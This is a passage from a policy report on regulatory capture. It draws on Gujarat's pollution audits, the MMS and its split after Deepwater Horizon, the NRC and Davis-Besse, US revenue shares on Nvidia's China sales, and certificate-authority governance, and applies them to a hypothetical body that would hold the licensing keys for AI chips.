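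The accuracy score for each pollutant was the auditor's reading minus the engineers' reading, divided by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings. The researchers averaged the scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor agreed with the engineers on average, although errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. For particulates, auditors still reported suspiciously many readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but far fewer than before:

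| Particulate readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new system, where the factories could not dismiss them. The improvement therefore came from the same firms behaving differently, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

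Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* translates into a 28% cut in emissions. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made the biggest cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or a power cutoff for most factories that it caught at more than ten times the limit, but seldom made such threats over small violations. The share of factories that met the limits barely changed.

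Accurate audits would do little good if the key-holding body were afraid to refuse licences to a large developer. The developer would have little reason to find missing chips, just as a factory slightly over the pollution limit had little reason to clean up.

The experiment tested the new system as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign them at random. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without surprise checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. Even with surprise checks, auditors known for leniency would still attract business if factories could choose their auditors.

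### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat adopted the system. Its pollution board approved changes in 2012 and in January 2015 issued a revised scheme with random assignment, a set fee and repeat checks by academic experts, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Since March 2015 software has assigned the auditors, so neither officials nor factories can choose them. J-PAL still described the scheme as the state's policy in 2022. No comparable measurement exists of how honestly auditors have reported since the experiment ended. Duflo and colleagues had warned that results might weaken over time, for example if the engineers doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

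Another state, Odisha, introduced a similar arrangement in 2017 for moderately polluting factories. Each factory pays a fixed annual fee, and the state's pollution control board picks the auditor at random and pays for the audit (Odisha State Pollution Control Board, 2017).

The national government followed in August 2025, when India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of auditors and bar them from checking a project for which they have done other work. But the rules also let a project's owner assign an audit, and they leave the fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can hire auditors for "self-compliance". If officials came to rely on these auditors' reports, the old conflict of interest would return. Officials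 will be strongly tempted to do so, because nearly half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in early 2025.

### Choice, deadlines and money

The strongest evidence is against letting firms choose who checks them. Factories in Gujarat could replace auditors who reported bad news, so many auditors made up data. A drug company cannot take its application to a second American regulator, and it pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The FDA has made mistakes under the fee system, but nothing in its record resembles what happened in Gujarat.

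The harm from deadlines is less certain but still likely, because several studies found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines. How much the five-year renewal adds is hard to tell, because every drug since 1992 has gone through the same system, and researchers have no comparison group reviewed under deadlines set without the industry.

There is little evidence that industry money does harm by itself. The Gujarat experiment did not test this, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool and the factories in the new system paid nothing towards their audits. The current schemes in Gujarat and Odisha combine industry money with random assignment, but nobody has evaluated them as carefully. A fee that depends on the decision would clearly be worse than a flat one. For example, a government that took a share of licensed chip sales would lose money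 each time it refused a licence.

A licensing scheme could accidentally let chip owners choose their regulator if several governments held keys and a chip accepted a licence from any one of them. Owners would apply to the most lenient government, which might attract data centres by being lenient. Requiring signatures from several governments would prevent this.

Private auditors might also count chips at data centres on the body's behalf. Random assignment would protect less here than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories. If there were three qualified auditors and five large chip owners, every auditor could expect to audit every owner again and might want to sell them other services. The owners could also afford much larger bribes than the factories could. If an auditor had a 20% chance of getting caught and would then lose $2 million of future work, the expected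 cost of a false report would be $400,000. A company that would lose $4.8 million from one day without its chips could pay more than that. The body would need more frequent checks or criminal penalties, and should use private auditors only for work that someone else can repeat, such as counting chips or reading their device numbers.

Deadlines would be harder to avoid than at the FDA, because working chips would stop when their licence ran out, whereas a late drug review keeps patients waiting and loses the company future sales. An officer with doubts about an application would feel growing pressure to sign as the expiry date approached. One answer is to allow a single extension of a few days, much like the one in the FDA's proposed letter, so that the chips keep running while the officer finishes the review. Unlimited extensions would amount to a renewal that nobody had approved.

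### A levy paid mostly by one firm

The FDA collects fees from many companies. A company with 50 approved products would pay about $20 million a year in product fees, less than 2% of the programme's total of more than $1 billion. A key-holding body might have only a few large payers.

Suppose the body costs $200 million a year and employs 500 people at $400,000 each, including overheads. Five companies own five million licensed chips between them and pay $40 per chip.

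| Company | Chips | Annual levy | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000,000 | $120 million | 60% |
| B | 750,000 | $30 million | 15% |
| C | 500,000 | $20 million | 10% |
| D | 500,000 | $20 million | 10% |
| E | 250,000 | $10 million | 5% |

The levy would cost Company A little relative to its revenue. At the earlier illustrative rent of $2 an hour, its chips earn $6 million an hour, so 20 hours' rent would cover its levy for the year. But that money pays for 300 of the body's 500 staff. If A persuaded Congress to cut the levy by 10%, it would save only $12 million, but the body would lose $20 million and have to dismiss 50 people. A company in A's position would gain far more from having fewer inspectors than from the lower bill.

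The way the body charges the levy also matters. If companies paid for each licence as they received it, refusing A's licences for 18 days would cost the body

$120 million × 18/365 = $5.9 million,

or the annual cost of about 15 staff. Officials would know that a refusal could threaten their colleagues' jobs. The body could avoid this by billing each company for the chips it owned the year before, whether or not it received licences for them. That would not help if A moved its chips to a country outside the scheme, which would reduce the levy permanently.

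A reserve of $120 million would let the body survive a year without A's money, which would give it time to adjust. Saving this over five years would raise the levy from $40 to $44.80 per chip, a trivial increase next to the $17,520 a year that each chip earns. The main risk is that a legislature short of money or friendly to A might take the reserve.

Capping what any one company may contribute would in effect make smaller companies subsidise the largest one, which is a barrier to entry of the kind that Stigler described. With a cap of 25%, A would pay $50 million and the other four would have to pay the remaining $150 million, or $75 per chip. B would then pay $56.25 million, which is more than A pays and more than the cap allows, although B owns a quarter as many chips as A.

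Taxpayers could cover the $70 million that A no longer paid. This would reduce the body's dependence on A, but the body would have to ask Congress for the money every year, and A would have lobbyists there. A trigger like the FDA's would make this worse, because if Congress cut public funding below the set level, the body could not collect the levy either. A law that set the levy for ten years, with automatic increases for inflation and for the number of chips, would give A fewer chances to bargain, but it would also make an overfunded or badly run body harder to correct.

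## Offshore oil and nuclear power

A levy on chip owners would only have to cover the key-holding body's costs, but governments sometimes earn money from the activity they license, or promote it as national policy, while asking the same officials to keep it safe. The United States did this with offshore oil and nuclear power, and in both cases a later government moved safety regulation into a separate body. The United States has since put the offshore regulator back with the office that leases the seabed. It has also begun claiming a share of the price when BIS lets Nvidia sell chips to China.

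### The Minerals Management Service

In 1982, Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS). It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on the oil and gas they produced, and enforced safety rules on their rigs. Two older agencies had shared this work, and an independent commission found that one of them was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in royalties. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* shows that Congress's auditors and the House Appropriations Committee both supported combining these functions in one agency. Most critics wanted Watt to combine even more.

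By 2008 the service was collecting more than $8 billion a year. The *Macondo Investigation Report* (2016) by the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, shows that the service's safety work did not keep up with the industry. Oil production on the federal seabed rose by 185% between 1982 and 2007, while the number of staff working on permits and inspections fell by 36% between 1983 and 2010. The offices on the Gulf of Mexico had about 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities.

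### Gifts in Colorado and Louisiana

Some companies paid their royalties in oil or gas instead of cash, and a small MMS team in Colorado sold it for more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2006. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of MMS Oil Marketing Group* (2008) found that 19 employees, about a third of the team, had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies between 2002 and 2006. Two of them had accepted gifts on at least 135 occasions. A few had used cocaine or marijuana, and two had had sex with people from companies they dealt with.

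The nine employees whom investigators examined most closely had received gifts worth less than $7,000 between them, and the companies' representatives denied getting anything in return. Cultural capture explains the staff's conduct better than bribery does. They thought of themselves as oil traders, and one told investigators that the team's goal was to be "part of industry". Nearly all of those involved had attended ethics briefings every year, and in 2006 a group of them began drafting separate ethics rules for the team. Representatives of one oil company said Energy Department officials routinely turned down the same kind of hospitality, so the job did not require accepting it.

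Devaney (2008), the department's inspector general, told Congress in *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney* that the worst problem was a "culture of exclusivity", though most of the team had taken no part. The people involved sold oil and did not inspect rigs, so the scandal is poor evidence that pursuing revenue had weakened safety.

A second investigation did concern safety inspectors. *Investigative Report* (Kendall, 2010) described how inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had let the industry treat them to meals, shooting contests and a trip to a college football game. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company. Another wrote in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway." Many inspectors had grown up with the people they inspected and had worked on the same platforms.

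Most of the gifts stopped after January 2007, when the service dismissed a supervisor in New Orleans for accepting one. Enforcing an ordinary rule against one senior person apparently changed what everyone else thought was acceptable, though it could not change friendships that went back to childhood.

### Deepwater Horizon and the division of the agency

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig leased by BP, killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf over the next three months. A presidential commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. It also blamed the government. Bob Graham, its co-chair, said regulators had been "consistently outmatched" and that the desire for revenue had led to "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's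 *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the Gulf's animals and did not explain how to stop a deepwater blowout.

It is less clear that the industry had captured the agency. Carrigan found that MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings on offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one in the 14 years before the spill, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. Presidents Bush and Obama both opened more of the seabed, and by early 2010 more Americans gave priority to economic growth than to the environment. The oil companies benefited from this, but MMS was also doing what politicians and many voters wanted. Under Carpenter and Moss's test,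 a regulator that is lenient for that reason is not captured, although its leniency can be just as dangerous.

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered that MMS be split into three agencies. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalties in October 2010. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety.

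Carrigan considers the change largely symbolic. The royalty staff had always worked in Colorado, far from the engineers on the Gulf. The two offshore bureaus still shared a building in New Orleans and a computer system, and one official promised that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems. The CSB criticised the split because the directors of leasing and safety both answered to the same assistant secretary, and ultimately to an interior secretary who was still responsible for oil production. Less than two years after the spill, members of Congress were pressing the head of the safety bureau to approve drilling permits faster.

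The split did give safety its own director and budget. Rules introduced at about the same time required companies to test their blowout prevention equipment more thoroughly and to have outside experts check their well designs. Any later improvement in safety could have come from those rules instead, so the effect of the split is hard to measure.

### Two of the three parts reunited

The Trump administration has reversed most of the division. In 2025 the Interior Department began to centralise administrative work, such as human resources and computing, from all its bureaus, but left leasing and safety separate. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Royalty collection stays outside it to avoid conflicts of interest.

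The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that having two sets of managers and computer systems was wasteful, and that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. It also attributes the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to failures by companies, not to the way MMS was organised. That is a fair account of the immediate causes, but it leaves out the commission's criticism of MMS. The order also commits the new agency to the president's policy of "energy dominance", so its director has to promote drilling as well as police it.

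*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the old agency fear the merger will weaken oversight. Two senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to examine it (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said the merger was a long-discussed attempt at efficiency and not the result of pressure by oil companies. Nobody has published evidence that contradicts Noe.

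Staffing may matter more than how the regulators are organised. The offshore regulators had 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, according to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing industry news site. The merged agency will also have to oversee seabed mining, which is new to the United States.

Its first acting director, Matt Giacona, left eight weeks after the order to join Halliburton, one of the three companies the commission had blamed for the blowout. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for oilfield services firm Halliburton* gave his last day as September 4. Giacona had been in charge of both leasing and safety, and Halliburton earns more when companies drill more, though his move does not show that he did the company any favours.

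### A government share of chip sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. At about the same time, BIS began issuing the export licences they had been waiting for. President Trump said he had asked Jensen Huang for 20% and settled for 15%.

The arrangement had two legal problems. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS from charging a fee for handling a licence application. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected at least 15% but had not issued a regulation requiring it. Little money was at stake, because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the main chip concerned, the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

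When Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, the government's share rose to 25%. The following month he gave the share a legal form by imposing a 25% tariff on the H200 and similar chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on grounds of national security. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China, so they incur the tariff when they enter the country. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

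In late February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had licences for small quantities of H200s but had not yet earned any revenue from them, so the tariff had probably raised little or nothing from this trade. Congress may also restrict the trade through the AI OVERWATCH Act, which was still pending in early December.

Even a share that has raised little money changes the government's reasons for granting a licence. Suppose a sale is worth V, would bring the country other benefits of B and is expected to do harm of H. A government that ignored revenue would approve the sale if B were at least as large as H. If it takes a share s of the price and counts the money as a benefit, it will approve the sale whenever

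B + sV ≥ H.

If the government takes a share s of a sale worth V, it will accept sV more in expected harm. For example, a $1 billion sale might bring $100 million in other benefits and $300 million in expected harm to national security. Without a share, the government should refuse the sale. With a 25% share, it would receive $250 million, so the total benefit would appear to be $350 million and it would approve the sale.

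The calculation is partly misleading, because if Nvidia bears the cost of the tariff, the $250 million only moves from an American company to the Treasury and the country is no richer. But the money arrives within months and appears in the government's accounts, whereas the harm is uncertain and investigators might never trace it to a particular sale.

A tax can also discourage dangerous sales by making them less profitable, if the rate rises with the danger. A flat 25% tax takes the same share of a sale whether the buyer is harmless or supplies the Chinese army.

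The tariff goes to the Treasury, not BIS, so licensing officers do not depend on it for their salaries. MMS inspectors did not collect royalties either. In both cases, the politicians above them have the conflict of interest. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China in a year, the government would receive $2.5 billion, more than ten times what Congress gave BIS for 2026. An under secretary who wanted to refuse those sales would have to explain the loss to a president who had personally negotiated the government's share.

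Renewable chip licences would make this kind of conflict permanent. Suppose the government took 25% of the rental value of every licensed chip. It would collect $1.2 million a day from the developer with 100,000 chips renting at $2 an hour. Refusing that developer's licences for 18 days would cost the government $21.6 million, so the developer would hardly need to lobby.

Trump asked for the money and Nvidia argued for a smaller share, so this is not capture by industry. The result for the public could still be much the same, and the remedies for capture would not help, since no official has accepted a gift or a job. Protecting the public would require a rule that the government's income cannot rise with the number of licences it grants. The 2018 act's ban on fees was close to such a rule, but the administration avoided it by collecting the money at a different point in the chip's journey.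 Congress would have to amend the same ban before BIS could fund a licensing system through a levy on chip owners.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, was responsible for both encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and making sure the stations were safe. Critics said it could not be trusted to regulate an industry it was promoting. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's experts testified that their superiors had discouraged doubts about the emergency systems that cool a reactor if it loses its water.

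The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by five commissioners from both parties. Research and development went to a different agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Concern about safety was one reason for the split. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government also wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy.

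The separation went much further than the later division of MMS, because the NRC does not answer to a cabinet secretary who is also responsible for promoting an industry. But most of the NRC's first employees came from the AEC and kept its habits. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, more than four years after the split.

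### Resident inspectors and rotation

The NRC began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after Three Mile Island. Most sites now have at least two. Resident inspectors have an office at the plant and can go almost anywhere without an escort, so they see how people behave on an ordinary day, while visiting inspectors mostly see what the company has prepared for them. But an inspector who spends years among a plant's staff may come to trust them too much, so the NRC normally moves residents to another site within seven years. NRC employees may not own shares in companies that run reactors.

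Britain's offshore safety regulator moves inspectors sooner. It tries to assign those who deal most with one company to a different company every two or three years, according to the CSB. Elizabeth Birnbaum, the last permanent director of MMS, also proposed regular rotation because many inspectors lived in the same communities as the people they regulated, the Ecological Society of America reported. In Lake Charles, an inspector with friends on every platform in the district would have had to move to another part of the coast, not just change companies.

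Rotating inspectors between sites loses some of their knowledge of each site. If a new inspector takes a year to understand a site, two years of a three-year posting are fully useful, compared with six years of a seven-year posting. Frequent moves also put off people with families. The right length depends on how quickly inspectors learn compared with how quickly they become too friendly with the people they inspect, and nobody has measured either very precisely.

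A key-holding body could fairly easily rotate the people who count chips at data centres, because one data centre is much like another. Firmware specialists would be harder to move. An engineer who had spent three years studying Nvidia's licence check would be far less useful on another company's chips, and most of the important work would concern Nvidia. The body could assign two engineers to each chipmaker for four years each, replacing one every two years. One of them would then always have at least two years' experience, and a colleague would notice if either grew close to the company.

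### Davis-Besse

Resident inspectors and an independent commission did not prevent the NRC's best-known failure. In 2001 the commission learned that metal tubes passing through the lids of some reactors were cracking. If a tube broke off, the reactor could lose cooling water quickly. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their lids by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the reactor shut down for refueling the following spring.

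NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31, 2001. After meetings with FirstEnergy, the commission dropped the order and let the reactor run until February 16, 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity about the size of an American football through the steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

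The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a desire to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision. The inspector general also found that staff had acted as if they needed absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the legal test was only whether they had reasonable assurance that it was safe. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, rejected the finding, saying the staff had made a reasonable technical judgement given what they knew at the time.

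FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the lid, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. As with Boeing, some of the failure was due to deception, not capture. But the deception does not explain why officials considered the company's costs at all. The officials had no jobs or shares at stake, and FirstEnergy's fees to the NRC did not depend on the date of the shutdown. They seem to have shared the company's view that closing a working reactor was a drastic step that needed an overwhelming reason.

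Officials at a key-holding body might easily become as reluctant to stop a training run as the NRC was to shut down Davis-Besse. The 47 extra days that Davis-Besse gained would be worth about $226 million to a developer with 100,000 chips, at $4.8 million a day. A licence that expires automatically should help, because the developer would have to show that it qualified for a new one, whereas the NRC had to justify ordering a shutdown. That advantage would disappear if staff came to treat renewal as normal and demanded proof of danger before refusing it.

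### Hourly fees

Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the commission recovers nearly all of it from the industry through annual charges and hourly fees for reviews and inspections. The CSB favours such systems because they keep money coming when politicians lose interest. It contrasts them with the funding of the federal mine safety agency, which Congress separated from the Interior Department after a series of disasters in the 1970s. That agency depended on ordinary appropriations, and by 2007 its budget was 15% below its 1979 peak after inflation.

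Like the FDA's application fee, an hourly fee does not depend on the regulator's decision. British experience also suggests that it need not make inspectors timid. Britain's offshore regulator began charging companies by the hour in 1999. According to the CSB, a study for the regulator found that inspectors issued more enforcement notices afterwards, and that most of the companies interviewed saw no harm to the relationship. Serious accidents were too rare for the study to show whether workers were any safer.

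A licensor that takes a share of sales gains by approving them, whereas one that bills by the hour gains by taking longer. Critics of the NRC, which bills by the hour, think it has gained in this way.

### The case that the NRC was too strict

Many supporters of nuclear power believe the NRC's real failing was excessive caution. They argue that a regulator with no duty to promote reactors gets blamed if one melts down but gets no credit for the clean electricity a new one would supply, so it keeps adding requirements, however small the risk. NuScale, which designs small reactors, estimated that it had spent more than $500 million to win approval for its first design. Only two of the reactors whose construction the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation.

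Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are also evidence against the argument. The NRC licensed them in 2012, but construction ran years late and billions of dollars over budget, and they did not start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024. Companies abandoned or never started building several other reactors after the NRC licensed them. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in 2023, ten months after the NRC certified the reactor's design, because the electricity would have cost too much. Strict regulation can also raise building costs, so the NRC may be partly to blame, but licensing was not the only obstacle.

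Strict rules can also be a sign of capture by established firms, but that seems unlikely at the NRC, since the owners of existing plants have complained about it as much as anyone. The criticism is better understood as a warning about separating safety regulation from industry promotion. A key-holding body with safety as its only duty might refuse useful research because nobody would blame it for a discovery that never happened. Allowing appeals and publishing the reasons for each refusal would be a safer remedy than giving the body a duty to promote the chip industry.

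### The commission since 2025

President Trump accepted the critics' case in an executive order of May 23, 2025, which told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and limit its hourly fees. The order also told the commission to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. In 2024 Congress had already ordered the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Both changes gave the NRC the kind of reasons to approve reactors that Congress had tried to remove in 1974, though neither made it a promoter of nuclear power like the AEC.

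In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner, without giving a cause, although the 1974 act allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned the following month. In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh chairman. Nieh had run the NRC's reactor office and then worked for Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle.

Some reactors now bypass the commission. On the same day as the order on the NRC, Trump told the Energy Department to speed up its own approval of privately built test reactors. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors and shared the new versions with the companies concerned, without telling the public. The department inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear technology, so a single agency again both promotes these reactors and regulates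 their safety.

### Above the regulator

Separating regulation from promotion did make it easier to act against the industry. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. In Japan, by contrast, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that the industry had captured its regulators. Japan created an independent regulator in 2012. Two countries are too few to show that separation made the difference, especially as a tsunami caused the Japanese accident, but officials had known of that danger and had not made the plant's owner act.

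Separating regulators from promoters could not stop employees from taking their old outlook to a new agency, as the NRC's early staff did, or from sympathising with a company's costs, as at Davis-Besse. It also could not protect a regulator from a president who controlled both agencies. Burgum could reunite leasing and safety with a four-page order because Salazar had divided them by order and Congress had never written the division into law. The NRC had a statute and remained a separate agency, but it still lost a commissioner and some of its freedom.

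BIS is in a weaker position than either. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, and in 2025 Trump gave the department a programme to promote exports of American AI technology, including chips. The commerce secretary therefore both promotes AI chip exports and decides who may not buy the chips. If BIS held the licensing keys, the secretary would also decide which chips kept running after the sale. Moving the keys to an agency outside Commerce would remove that conflict, but only an act of Congress could stop the next secretary or president from moving them back.

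## Industry groups that already hold cryptographic keys

An industry consortium could keep the licensing keys away from any single commerce secretary. Private groups already control keys that other people depend on. Browser makers and certificate sellers run the system that identifies websites, and film studios and electronics companies control the keys for Blu-ray discs. ICANN, a non-profit organisation, guards the key at the top of the internet's naming system. None of them decides anything as valuable as who may train an AI model, but all three have long records of managing keys.

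### How browsers recognise websites

A browser needs some way to tell a bank's website from an impostor's. The website sends a certificate, a small file that contains the site's name and public key, signed by a company called a certificate authority. The browser comes with a list of authorities that its maker has approved. If one of them signed the certificate, the page opens normally; otherwise, the user sees a warning that drives most visitors away.

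Before signing, the authority should check that the applicant controls the site. The site's owner usually pays for the certificate, although Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority funded by sponsors, issues them for free. Most authorities therefore earn their money from the people they are supposed to check, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. A website owner can't avoid the problem by choosing a strict authority, because any approved authority, including a careless one in another country, can sign a certificate for any site.

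In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created at least 531 false certificates, including one that worked for Google's websites. Somebody used that certificate to spy on people behind about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had passed its regular audits. It discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public or the browser makers. The browser makers learned of it at the end of August, after an Iranian user's browser rejected the false certificate. They removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt within a month.

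Even in an emergency, a certificate authority with an important customer got slightly gentler treatment. The Dutch government had bought certificates from DigiNotar for its websites, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, at first spared those certificates because Dutch officials had vouched for them. Mozilla dropped the exception a few days later, when an investigation showed that the intruder might have reached the systems behind them too.

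### Public logs of certificates

Google engineers responded to DigiNotar by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search. It works in five steps:

1. The authority sends a draft of each new certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed and dated receipt, which commits it to adding the certificate, normally within a day.
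3. The authority attaches the receipts to the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that has too few receipts.
5. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

A log operator can't delete an entry unnoticed. Software turns each entry into a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the entry. It then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one number represents the whole log. Proving that a certificate is among n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a log with a billion entries.

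In September 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that it had never ordered. It came from Symantec, whose authorities had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates at the start of that year. Symantec said employees had created it during a test, and dismissed them. Researchers found more improper certificates in the logs in January 2017. Two months later Google said Symantec had let other companies issue at least 30,000 certificates without proper supervision. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of wrongly issued certificates at 127.

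After months of negotiation, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. By then Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. DigiNotar had lost its business in a few weeks, while Symantec had more than a year to respond. DigiNotar's case was more serious, because an intruder had used its keys. But abruptly banning Symantec's certificates would also have broken a large part of the web, and users would have blamed their browsers.

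A log reveals a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, and only if somebody checks it. It does not record applications that an authority wrongly refused. That hardly matters for website owners, who can apply to another authority, but it would be a serious gap in a log of chip licences.

Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, lost Chrome's trust without suffering a break-in. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) traces its persistent technical problems to 2020. In 2024 Entrust put off cancelling more than 20,000 certificates that broke a technical rule, partly to spare its customers the disruption. Google announced in June that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, and its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) gives November 12 as the final date. Certificates issued earlier would work until they expired. Google's reasons, quoted in *Chrome's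 Entrust Certificate Distrust*, were six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and no measurable progress.

In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), expressed disappointment and said the company was committed to improvement. Wilkinson also told customers that there had been "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. That may be true of the individual errors, but Google's complaint was that Entrust kept making them and was slow to fix them. In early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another certificate authority.

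### Why browser makers did the disciplining

Website owners had little reason to punish a bad certificate authority, because they wanted a certificate that browsers would accept and gained nothing when the authority was careful with other people's sites. The Gmail users in Iran had good reason to object, but they had never paid DigiNotar and had probably never heard of it.

Browser makers have different interests. They lose users if criminals can impersonate banks, and they do not depend on certificate fees. They can also drop an authority with a software update. *Entrust situation*, by the DigiCert executives Rowley and Trzupek, puts Chrome's market share at about 65%. Almost no one would buy certificates that fail in two-thirds of browsers, so Google can close a company's certificate business without asking a court or a regulator.

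Google also runs its own certificate authority. Its notice told Entrust's customers to move to another authority on Chrome's list, which includes Google's. There is no evidence that Google dropped Entrust to gain customers, and Mozilla, which sells no certificates, also dropped it. But a company in Entrust's position has no independent body to appeal to. A 2024 European Union law limits browser makers' discretion by requiring them to recognise certain certificates from authorities approved by member states. Hundreds of security researchers objected that a government could use such an authority to spy on people.

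The industry writes its common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, which describes itself as a voluntary group of certificate issuers and suppliers of browsers and similar software (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). Website owners and the public have no vote. A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers (reprinted in CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC095v3*, 2026) and more than half of those cast by browser makers. If 30 issuers and four browser makers vote, 11 issuers or two browser makers can block a proposal.

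Browser makers can also act outside the forum. In 2019 all seven that voted supported a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, but it failed because 20 of the 33 issuers voted against it. Apple then announced that its browser would reject longer certificates, and Google and Mozilla did the same, so issuers had to follow the new limit from September 2020.

Apple later proposed a much larger cut in the maximum certificate lifetime, from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted for it in April 2025, none voted against and five, including Entrust, abstained, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla as the four browser makers in favour. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according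 to SSLInsights' *CA/Browser Forum’s 47-Day Certificate Roadmap*. Issuers will also have to check more often that an applicant still controls a site, because the ballot eventually reduces the time they can rely on an earlier check from 398 days to ten (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*).

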